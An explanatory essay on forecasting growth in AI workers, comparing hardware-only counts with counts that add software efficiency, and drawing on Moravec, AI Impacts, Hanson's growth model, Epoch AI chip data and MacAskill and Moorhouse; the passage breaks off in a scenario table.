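# Hardware or software: what limits the growth of machine intelligence, and what each answer implies for economic forecasts

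## What is being counted: hardware, software and the number of human-level systems

Forecasts of the growth of machine intelligence estimate how much cognitive work AI systems will be able to do in a given year, usually expressed as an equivalent number of human workers or researchers. The estimates combine hardware, which is the stock of computer chips that AI runs on, with software, which covers the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much useful work a chip delivers. Both have grown quickly. Forecasters disagree about how to combine them, and the choice affects economic forecasts because growth models use the number of AI workers to project output.

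Suppose a group of data centres can run one million AI systems, each able to replace a human researcher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows by a factor of very roughly 2.5 a year, and the efficiency with which models run by a factor of about 10. A forecaster who counts only hardware growth multiplies the million by 2.5 each year and expects about 16 million systems after three years. A forecaster who also counts efficiency gains on the same chips multiplies by 25 each year and expects about 16 billion, roughly twice the number of people alive.

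### Hardware, software and effective compute

Hardware, or compute, here means physical capacity, the number of operations the available chips can perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes software and infrastructure in "compute", which would blur the distinction at issue here between hardware and software.

Software progress is any improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that yields the same performance from less compute, or better performance from the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate both the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability and the rise in capability for a given training budget. The difference matters when counting workers, because halving the compute needed to run a system allows twice as many copies on the same hardware, while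 making the system more capable without changing that compute does not change the number of copies.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes better algorithms as having the same effect as a larger fleet of hardware. Better software improves every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips bought from then on. For example, software that doubles efficiency doubles the effective compute of the whole fleet at once, but replacing a tenth of the fleet with chips that are twice as fast adds 10 per cent. The research institute Epoch AI builds this difference in timing into *GATE* (2025), its economic model of automation.

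An operator can use compute for training, inference or experiments, but only inference runs AI workers. Training compute creates a model and is needed once per model, since anyone who holds the finished model can copy it without training it again. Inference compute runs the model, and every hour of work uses more of it. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. While a chip is being used for training or experiments, it is not available to run an AI worker.

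Within limits, more inference compute can substitute for more training compute. In *GATE*, using 100 times as much compute on a task can substitute for a training run about 10 times larger. This may allow a model to do a harder task, but each AI worker then needs 100 times as much inference compute, so the same chips can run only a hundredth as many workers.

Mixing up the kinds of compute can also cause hardware growth to be counted as software progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse support their tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency partly with falling prices, but cheaper chips also lower prices. They also cite the growth of effective training compute, which includes a 4.5-fold yearly increase in physical training compute. Some of the "software" factor in the opening case is therefore hardware used for training instead of for running copies. It is also uncertain how gains in training translate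 into lower running costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability, but note that one set of results on language models implies that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. In that case, a tenfold gain in training yields only about a 3.2-fold gain in running efficiency, and the million systems become about 500 million after three years instead of 16 billion.

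### The AI population

The AI population is the number of human-level systems that can run at once on the available inference compute. A human-level system, in turn, is an AI able to replace a human worker or researcher in whatever tasks a given model considers, and authors set that bar at different heights. The count follows from an identity that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use in their model of AI research:

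N = A × K / c

N is the AI population, A is software efficiency (set to 1 at the start), K is inference compute, and c is the compute one system needs at the starting efficiency.

An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 10^15 operations a second. An operator with 100,000 of them, all devoted to inference, has a total capacity K of 10^20 operations a second. If one human-level system needs 10^16 operations a second, or ten chips, the operator can run N = 10,000 systems. If the hardware then doubles each year and software efficiency A triples from a starting value of 1, after two years K has grown fourfold and A ninefold, so N is 360,000, compared with 40,000 if A had stayed at 1.

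Growth rates are easier to combine in log points, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. Taking logarithms turns the product in the identity into a sum, so when c is fixed, the growth rate of N is the growth rate of A plus that of K. If hardware doubles each year (0.69 log points) and software triples (1.10), the total is 1.79, which is a sixfold increase each year, or a doubling in under five months. Percentage increases cannot be added in this way, since increases of 100 and 200 per cent combine into one of 500 per cent. Log points also show how much each input contributes. Software supplies 1.10 of the 1.79 here, about three-fifths of the growth, and 2.30 of 3.22 in the opening case, a little over 70 per cent.

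The same sum also subtracts a term for c. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might each need much more compute, and that a large share of useful work might require them. If the operator's customers come to need systems that use four times as much compute, the number it can run falls from 360,000 to 90,000, assuming no change in chips or algorithms.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate N on today's hardware for a single developer, OpenAI, by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first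 figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Their range of 2 million to 200 million allows for a tenfold error in either direction and reflects only uncertainty about tokens per working day. In an earlier estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared daily AI output with the tokens a person "processes" while reading, thinking and writing, and arrived at 7 million.

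Denain, Ho and Sevilla count workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues ask how many expert-level systems could run if such systems existed and cost about as much to run as current ones. Neither figure therefore means that millions of artificial researchers are at work. The figures do show that c is among the least certain numbers in the calculation, even though it looks like a technical constant.

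An October 2026 report by Jason Li, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, counts agents by the memory on AI chips instead of the chips' speed. It finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents running at once, or billions if the agents used efficient open models. As in the opening case, the hardware is the same and the software differs. But the gap is a gain in A only to the extent that the efficient models can do the same work as the frontier models.

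A more basic objection to counting human-level systems is that it treats research labour as a single number. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out that a model built this way implies that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. The identity handles efficiency well, but it represents capability only as a "human-level" threshold, which someone has to define before counting the systems.

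### Two meanings of "binding constraint"

When people call hardware or software "the binding constraint" on machine intelligence, they may mean that it delays the first human-level system, or that it limits growth in the number of such systems once one exists.

Until someone builds the first human-level system, N is zero however large K is, because there is no such program for the chips to run. The date of that first system depends on whichever necessary ingredient arrives last, which might be enough training compute or an undiscovered algorithm. After that, the identity applies, and growth in N depends on how fast A and K grow.

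The answers can differ. Suppose that the operator with 100,000 chips lacks a crucial algorithm, and that researchers find it two years later, when the hardware has grown fourfold. Software limited how soon human-level systems could arrive, but the operator can run 40,000 of them on the first day, instead of the 10,000 that the original chips could have run. The capacity beyond what a single copy needs is called a hardware overhang. If the software then stops improving, N can rise only if the operator adds hardware or moves some over from training and experiments. A forecaster could thus call both software and hardware the constraint without contradiction, provided it is clear which question each claim answers.

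A sharp "first day" is a simplification. In both *GATE* and Tadepalli's model, AI takes over tasks gradually, so the same two questions apply to each task: whether AI can do it yet, and how many systems are available to do it. In *GATE*, the first depends mainly on training compute and the second on inference compute, and software efficiency raises both.

### When inputs cannot replace each other

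Once human-level systems exist, neither software efficiency (A) nor the stock of chips (K) is the binding constraint on their number (N), because N is the product of A and K. Doubling either one doubles N, whatever the level of the other. It is still useful to ask which is growing faster or which is cheaper to increase.

Lorries and drivers are different, because the scarcer input limits output. A firm with 100 lorries and 10 drivers can make only 10 deliveries at a time, and another lorry would not increase that number.

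Economists describe the range between such cases with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as with lorries and drivers. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and the plentiful one can largely replace the other. At 1, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to some power, as in the AI population identity.

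The usual formula for two inputs X and Z with equal weights is

Y = (½X^p + ½Z^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of X × Z, and at zero it becomes the smaller of the two. Start with one unit of each, which gives one unit of output, then increase X and leave Z alone:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when X grows 100-fold | Output when X grows 10,000-fold |
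|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.61 | 2.73 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE as a baseline for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one research task replaces another. At that elasticity, a hundredfold increase in one input nearly triples output, and a further hundredfold increase adds less than a tenth, because output is capped at just below three times its starting level. With an elasticity of 1 there is no cap, and each hundredfold increase multiplies output by ten. When inputs are complements, the limit takes effect gradually. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of one input still raises output by a third.

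So the argument about bottlenecks is mostly about factors outside the identity. AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as colleagues, and an economy needs both the tasks that AI can do and those it cannot yet do. A forecaster could accept the opening case's figure of 16 billion systems and still project modest growth by arguing that something those systems work with has not grown.

Forecasters who agree that AI could do human work take one of three positions on how to count AI systems. Some project the AI population from the growth of hardware alone. Others, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, multiply the growth of hardware by progress in software. Still others hold that the first human-level system will arrive only when the missing software is developed, and that the timing determines how much hardware will be available to run it.

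## The case for counting hardware alone

Forecasters who count only hardware hold software efficiency fixed in the AI population identity, so the number of human-level systems grows exactly as fast as the hardware that runs them. Software has improved a great deal, but hardware is easier to forecast. Outsiders can estimate how many chips exist from the revenues that chip companies publish, and there are no comparable sales figures for algorithmic efficiency. The price of computing has also fallen for some eighty years, through several changes of technology. And if researchers find better algorithms mainly because faster machines let them try more, a forecast of hardware already includes much of the progress in software.

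### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina because biologists understand it well and computer vision programs do a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he counts a million nerve fibres leaving the retina. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, updated about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

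Moravec checks his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent reason to expect that fraction.

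Moravec's estimate also assumes efficient software. The figure of 100 instructions per detection comes from efficient programs, and he says 10^14 would probably not be enough to simulate individual neurons. If the best available program for another mental task used a hundred times as many instructions as the brain's method would suggest, that task would require a hundred times as much computing power.

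Moravec expects the programs to follow the hardware because of the history of his field. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers grew about a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers kept working at about a million instructions a second because their laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Text recognition went from hand-written rules to learning from examples once computers passed about 100 million instructions a second. Computer chess, which had sponsors with large machines throughout, improved steadily during the decades when the rest of AI stalled. The chess comparison is the best of this evidence because it covers the same years with different hardware, although chess is also unusually easy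 to reduce to raw search.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec also describes how his own estimates of the brain's computing power rose. In 1974 he put it at about 10^12 operations a second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply that much computing power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10^14, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

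Between the last two forecasts, the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, yet the date hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. Steady exponential growth limits how far an error in the brain estimate moves the date. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 100 makes the forecast only ten years too early.

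### A formula for the date

The research project AI Impacts turned the comparison into a formula. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost than a human. The time until it exists is

years = log(required performance per dollar ÷ current performance per dollar) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

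AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, using the brain's internal communication as a proxy for its computing. Human labour costs very roughly $100 an hour, and hardware lasts about three years, so a buyer could pay $2.6 million for hardware that costs the same per hour. To match the brain at that price, hardware must deliver 4 to 130 billion operations a second per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 0.3 and 30 billion, and AI Impacts used growth rates of 16 to 78 per cent a year. Combining the extremes gives a date between 2003 and 2058 for hardware that matches the brain at the cost of human labour. AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions, including much wider estimates of the brain's computing, and settled on a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 per cent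 chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would come later.

AI Impacts assumes at least a hundred times as much computing per brain as Moravec, but he also assumed a much smaller budget. He required 10^14 operations a second for $1,000, or 100 billion operations a second per dollar, which is near the top of AI Impacts' range.

Hardware has since crossed most of that range. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips bought at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar (operations multiplied by the number of bits each handles), or about 88 billion 16-bit operations. Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second would therefore take about $1,100 worth of chips, close to his target and some years early, if each instruction is treated as one 16-bit operation. Performance per dollar is growing 49 per cent a year, which would bring it to the top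 of AI Impacts' range in about another year. These figures use peak speeds and leave out servers, buildings and electricity, but even a fivefold correction would add only four years.

The formula gives a date for hardware. AI Impacts cautions that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time only if hardware matters much more than software. In 2017 it reasoned that if the hardware might already exist, and human-level AI clearly did not, this was some evidence against hardware mattering that much. That evidence is stronger now that there is less doubt that the hardware exists. But the language models that set off today's enormous spending on chips appeared in the same years that hardware crossed the range, which is roughly what Moravec would have predicted.

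### Hanson's growth model

A date for the first machine worker leaves open what happens to output and wages afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, answers that question by adding machine workers to a standard growth model. His production equation is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, L is labour, M is ordinary computers that assist workers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. A and K have different meanings here from those in the AI population identity: A is the general level of technology, and K excludes computers. The exponents show how much each input matters, so that 1 per cent more labour raises output by α per cent. Hanson lets them add up to less than 1, which means that doubling every input less than doubles output.

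Labour is the sum of humans and machines:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace a person. The production equation adds the two, so one machine worker is a perfect substitute for one human worker. Ordinary computers enter the equation separately and make labour more productive, so the same technology can raise wages in one role and compete with workers in the other.

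The economy either consumes its output or turns it into capital. A unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output, while a computer or a machine worker costs P units of output, and P falls over time. Hanson singles out computers because their prices have long fallen much faster than other prices.

The next step is arbitrage. Investors buy each kind of capital until the last unit only just pays for itself. For ordinary capital the cost is interest, so one more unit of K adds output equal to the interest rate I, which Hanson holds constant when the economy grows steadily. A computer has to earn more than interest, because it loses value as newer machines get cheaper. If computer prices fall at a rate d, then

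extra yearly output from one more computer = (I + d) × P

When computer prices halve every two years, they fall by 0.35 log points a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a $10,000 computer must bring in about $4,000 a year to cover $500 in interest and $3,500 in lost value. As long as the interest rate and the rate of price decline stay constant, this required return falls exactly as fast as the price.

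The same rule decides when machine workers appear. A competitive wage equals the extra output from one more worker, αY/L. While computers are expensive, a machine worker would cost more to own than the wage it could earn, so investors build none and U is zero. Labour is then entirely human, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in recent history. Meanwhile the cost of owning a machine worker keeps falling. Once it reaches the wage, investors build machine workers until the two are equal:

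wage = (I + d) × P

The growth rate of output, g, follows from adding up the growth of the inputs. Let a be the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population. Ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, because its return is constant. The stock of computers grows at g + d, because investors spend a constant share of output on them and each one gets cheaper. Before machines replace labour, L grows at n. Afterwards L also grows at g + d, since investors now buy workers in the same way as they buy computers. Multiplying each growth rate by its exponent and solving for g gives

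before: g = (a + αn + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)d) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson uses exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

| | Before machines replace labour | After |
|---|---|---|
| General technology (a) | 1.00% | 1.00% |
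| Contribution of population growth | 0.38% | none |
| Contribution of cheaper computers | 0.69% | 9.36% |
| Sum of the three | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |

Growth rises tenfold because the sum in the growth formula becomes five times as large and the divisor halves. The sum rises because falling computer prices now act on inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27, up from 0.02. The divisor halves because labour, which used to grow with the human population regardless of the economy, now grows with output. More output pays for more workers, who produce more output. The 45 per cent is a continuous rate, equivalent to 57 per cent growth over a full year.

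### Falling wages and a growing machine population

After the transition, the wage equals the cost of owning a machine worker, so it halves every two years along with computer prices, a fall of about 29 per cent a year. After ten years, wages would be a thirty-second of their starting level. Rapid growth in output does not keep wages up, because investors respond by adding machine workers until the last one again earns only its cost. Hanson compares this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until wages fall to subsistence. A machine may cost less to maintain than a human, so wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

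The machine population has to grow faster than output for the same reason. Spending on machine workers rises with output at 0.45 log points a year, and the number of workers that each unit of spending buys rises by 0.35 log points a year, so the number of workers rises by 0.80. That is about 2.2-fold growth each year, while output grows 1.57-fold, so output per worker shrinks. Output per human rises very quickly. Humans who kept a constant fraction of the capital, including the machines or the debts that machines repay from their wages, would grow rich while their labour became almost worthless, but people who own nothing would not grow rich.

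Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and the growth rate depends heavily on one of those choices, the size of the three exponents. Raising all three by 20 per cent, and slowing general technological progress enough to keep growth before the transition the same, cuts the later doubling time from 18 months to under 6. The exponents then add up to 0.92 instead of 0.77, and the divisor shrinks from 0.23 to 0.08. If they added up to 1, as many growth models assume, the divisor would be zero and there would be no steady growth rate. The finding that growth speeds up is therefore much firmer than the 45 per cent figure.

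Hanson also assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, however fast the economy grows. When he instead lets it improve with production experience, starting from the same 16-year doubling time, growth changes after machines take over very little human work. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating. In his main model, the same change to 0.241 leaves a doubling time of 14 years. I would be wary of a model whose results depend on the third decimal place, and Hanson himself uses it only to show how conservative his main version is.

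Because a sudden switch from no machine workers to unlimited ones is unrealistic, Hanson also models a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then take more as they get cheaper. In his example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. For computers to go from a quarter of jobs to three-quarters, the ratio of output per person to the cost of computers has to rise about ninefold. If computer prices halve every two years, the ratio rises fourfold in four years, and growth in output per person of 22 per cent a year over the same period provides most of the rest. Human wages can keep rising for much of this time, because each automated job makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Wages eventually fall if there is a ceiling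 on the human advantage. Growth is slower if customers insist on human workers for some services.

Hanson cites his own extrapolation of economic history, which gives a median date of about 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, and notes that Moravec's hardware forecast pointed to roughly the same date. Growth has not sped up in this way, although the hardware arrived more or less on schedule. Hanson considered the date very uncertain, and his model does not depend on it, but the miss shows how little one can infer from a hardware trend about when the "after" equation starts to apply.

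### Where software belongs in the model

Hanson classifies software by how its price changes, and does not claim that it is unimportant. Software counts as part of M, with computers, if its price falls the way hardware prices do, and as part of K, with other capital, if its price behaves like that of factories and roads. He makes the split because hardware prices had long been falling unusually fast, and the model needs to separate capital whose price falls fast from other capital.

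A later version of the model explicitly separates hardware from software. Each automated job uses both, just as a human job uses raw labour and education. Hanson assumes that software costs as much per unit as ordinary capital and that only hardware gets cheaper quickly. The growth equation keeps its form, but the fast price decline now applies only to the hardware part of each job. He adds that the model can represent falling software prices as a shrinking human advantage over computers.

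The baseline numbers still depend on an assumption about software, because P is the price of a complete machine worker. Halving P every two years assumes that the worker gets cheaper exactly as fast as its chips. P would fall faster if software came to need fewer chips per worker, and more slowly if costly software had to be bought again for each new worker. A good argument for counting hardware alone, which Hanson does not use, is that the owner of a trained program can copy it freely, so another worker costs little more than its hardware.

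### How fast hardware is growing

The best current estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Its *AI Chip Sales* database converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of its 90 per cent intervals for individual chips span about a factor of two. This is imprecise by accounting standards, but much narrower than the hundredfold range in estimates of how many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could run.

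Growth figures differ mainly because they cover different chips and periods. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of all Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, a figure forecasters often quoted in 2025. When it included the other major designers, it found 3.3-fold yearly growth from 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after the release of ChatGPT. The newest estimate is of the capacity sold each quarter, not the total. That capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

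The total stock of AI chips need not grow at the same rate as yearly additions to it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, so they added about 13 million during 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, designers will sell about 33 million in 2026, and the total will reach 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 total. In 2027, the total would grow about 2.6-fold. A hardware-only forecaster can therefore defend a factor of about 2.5 a year for the near future, which happens to match the figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for inference compute. Because installation takes time, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were probably running at the end of 2025.

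Arithmetic speed may be the wrong measure for AI workers, however, because a language model that writes one token after another spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move that data, has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. In November 2026 Jason Li, writing for Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, combined speed, memory and communication between chips into one index and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Over three years, with no change in software, the first rate gives 97 times as many agents and the second 18 times, so even a forecast that ignores algorithms depends on which measure of hardware it uses.

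### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Performance per dollar is directly relevant to Hanson's P. It has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. For the chips customers actually bought since 2023, the doubling time was 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3. That estimate rests on only twelve quarters of data. Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then doubled in about a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

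Hanson's two-year halving time for hardware prices lies between the two estimates. In his equation, output doubles every 16 months if the halving time is 1.7 years, and every 23 months if it is 2.5 years. His results have held up well in this respect, and the uncertainty about hardware prices matters less than the uncertainty about his exponents.

The longer record supports the claim that the trend lasts, with interruptions. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) finds, across several price series, that the number of instructions a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. The pace varied between decades, and for the cheapest hardware from about 2011 to 2017 a tenfold gain would have taken 10 to 16 years. The 49 per cent a year since 2023 corresponds to a tenfold gain in just under six years, close to the long-run average. Some of the recent gains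 came from chip designers moving from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and they have little room to go lower.

Price trends account for less than half of current hardware growth. If hardware additions grow 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. This is consistent with reports from the largest cloud companies, which have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025, against $120 billion in 2024. Including data centres and other equipment, AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

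That sum is almost 1 per cent of world output. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year while the world economy grew at Hanson's pre-transition rate of 4.3 per cent, it would pass 10 per cent of world output in under five years. The number of chips is now growing slightly faster than Hanson's machine population, but for a different reason. In his model, spending on machines grows because output does, whereas spending on chips is now growing because investors are moving money into them from other uses. Their share of output cannot rise indefinitely. Once it stops rising, and if price trends hold, hardware would grow by about 50 per cent a year plus the economy's own growth rate, which machine workers may by then have begun to raise.

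Individual developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows for a few years by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five, after which their compute can grow no faster than the industry's.

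### Limits on supply

Buyers can get chips only as fast as manufacturers can make them, and production depends on a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features.

Epoch AI identifies advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors and memory, as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025 memory was perhaps the scarcest component, and Epoch AI finds that its share of AI chip component costs had risen from 52 to 63 per cent in under two years. Processor production is less of a constraint. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of advanced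 processor output, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers could therefore move processor capacity from phones and laptops to AI, but expanding memory and packaging output would require new factories.

Electricity is a slower constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips in the sales database would draw over 10 gigawatts. A data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so the total is comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, if computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, power use must nearly double each year. Five years of doubling would bring AI's power use to about 32 times New York State's peak demand.

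The record for power capacity at a single site has grown at the same pace, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Earlier, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated that the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

These limits bear on a central assumption of Hanson's model, that investors can turn output into any kind of capital at once. Under that assumption, a machine worker never earns more than its cost of production for long, because investors immediately build another. In 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent, even though new chips offered more computing per dollar. Under Hanson's arbitrage condition, that rental price should fall along with P, and after the transition it sets the wage. While memory or power is short, the owners of existing chips collect the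 difference between the rental price and the cost of production. The machine population grows only as fast as factories and power stations allow, and human wages fall later than one would predict from the price of a new chip.

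## The case for adding software progress to hardware

Better software can add AI workers even when chips are scarce. Doubling software efficiency adds as many as doubling the hardware, without new memory or power lines, so a forecast that leaves out software is too low whenever software improves. The error compounds. If efficiency doubles every year, a hardware-only forecast is too low by a factor of 2 after one year and about 1,000 after ten.

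Forecasters can treat chips as the scarce input and still count software progress. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calculates how many AI systems can run by dividing the operations that chips can perform by the operations that one system needs. Davidson notes that demand could push up chip prices once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, in which case the supply of chips would be the main limit on the number of systems. Even with a fixed supply, operators can run more systems by improving the software so that each system needs fewer operations.

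### How MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at 25

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the best-developed version of this count. It measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse's yearly factor of 25, which also appears in the opening case, is the product of 2.5 for inference compute and 10 for running efficiency.

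They estimate the 2.5 from indirect evidence. The computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and they assume that inference keeps a constant share of it. They check the estimate against the revenue of the large AI companies, which was growing two- to threefold a year, while each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. If revenue doubles and profit margins stay the same, inference compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.35, or 2.7. Their estimate still matches the recent growth in chip sales reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

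Trends in prices and in training both support the estimate that running efficiency improves tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025 customers could run Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge, for about $0.04. The price had fallen 500-fold in less than three years, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to tenfold a year. In training, physical compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective training compute was growing 13.5-fold a year, or "over 10x". If doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of given ability, running efficiency should also improve about tenfold a year.

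The result describes what developers could do if they used all the progress in training to make models cheaper and all the new inference compute to run more copies, while the ability of each system stayed fixed.

The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast. Their ratio compares annual increases of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Measuring the same increases in log points, 3.22 and 0.04, gives a ratio of about 80, which is easier to interpret. At these rates, the AI population would double every eleven weeks and the number of human researchers every 18 years.

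At such a rate, AI could go from a negligible part of research to most of it quickly. Suppose AI research effort starts at a thousandth of human effort. With 25-fold annual growth, it reaches about 2 per cent of human effort after one year, nearly 60 per cent after two, and 14 times human effort after three. With hardware growth alone, AI would take almost eight years to match human effort. A forecaster who leaves out software therefore expects several more years of warning.

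### Ten years with and without a feedback loop

In their moderate scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, so they do not extend current rates for a whole decade. If algorithms keep improving in the same proportion to training compute as now, this adds a further factor of about 1,000. In the same scenario, inference compute also grows 10,000-fold.

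Their rapid scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the software they run on. They give roughly even odds that such a loop would accelerate progress. To show that software has room to improve, they compare the computation used in human and machine learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 operations, so a future model trained with 10^29 would have used 100,000 times as many.

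Another pair of scenarios covers the decade after AI research effort equals human effort. The conservative scenario assumes that training compute has reached its power limit and that there is no feedback loop. The aggressive scenario assumes that parity comes early, while training runs can still grow much larger, and that the loop takes hold. The table shows ten-year growth factors for both scenarios, alongside the figures from counting inference hardware alone.

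| Scenario | Training compute | Training algorithms | Inference compute | AI research effort | Effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | not counted | not counted | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
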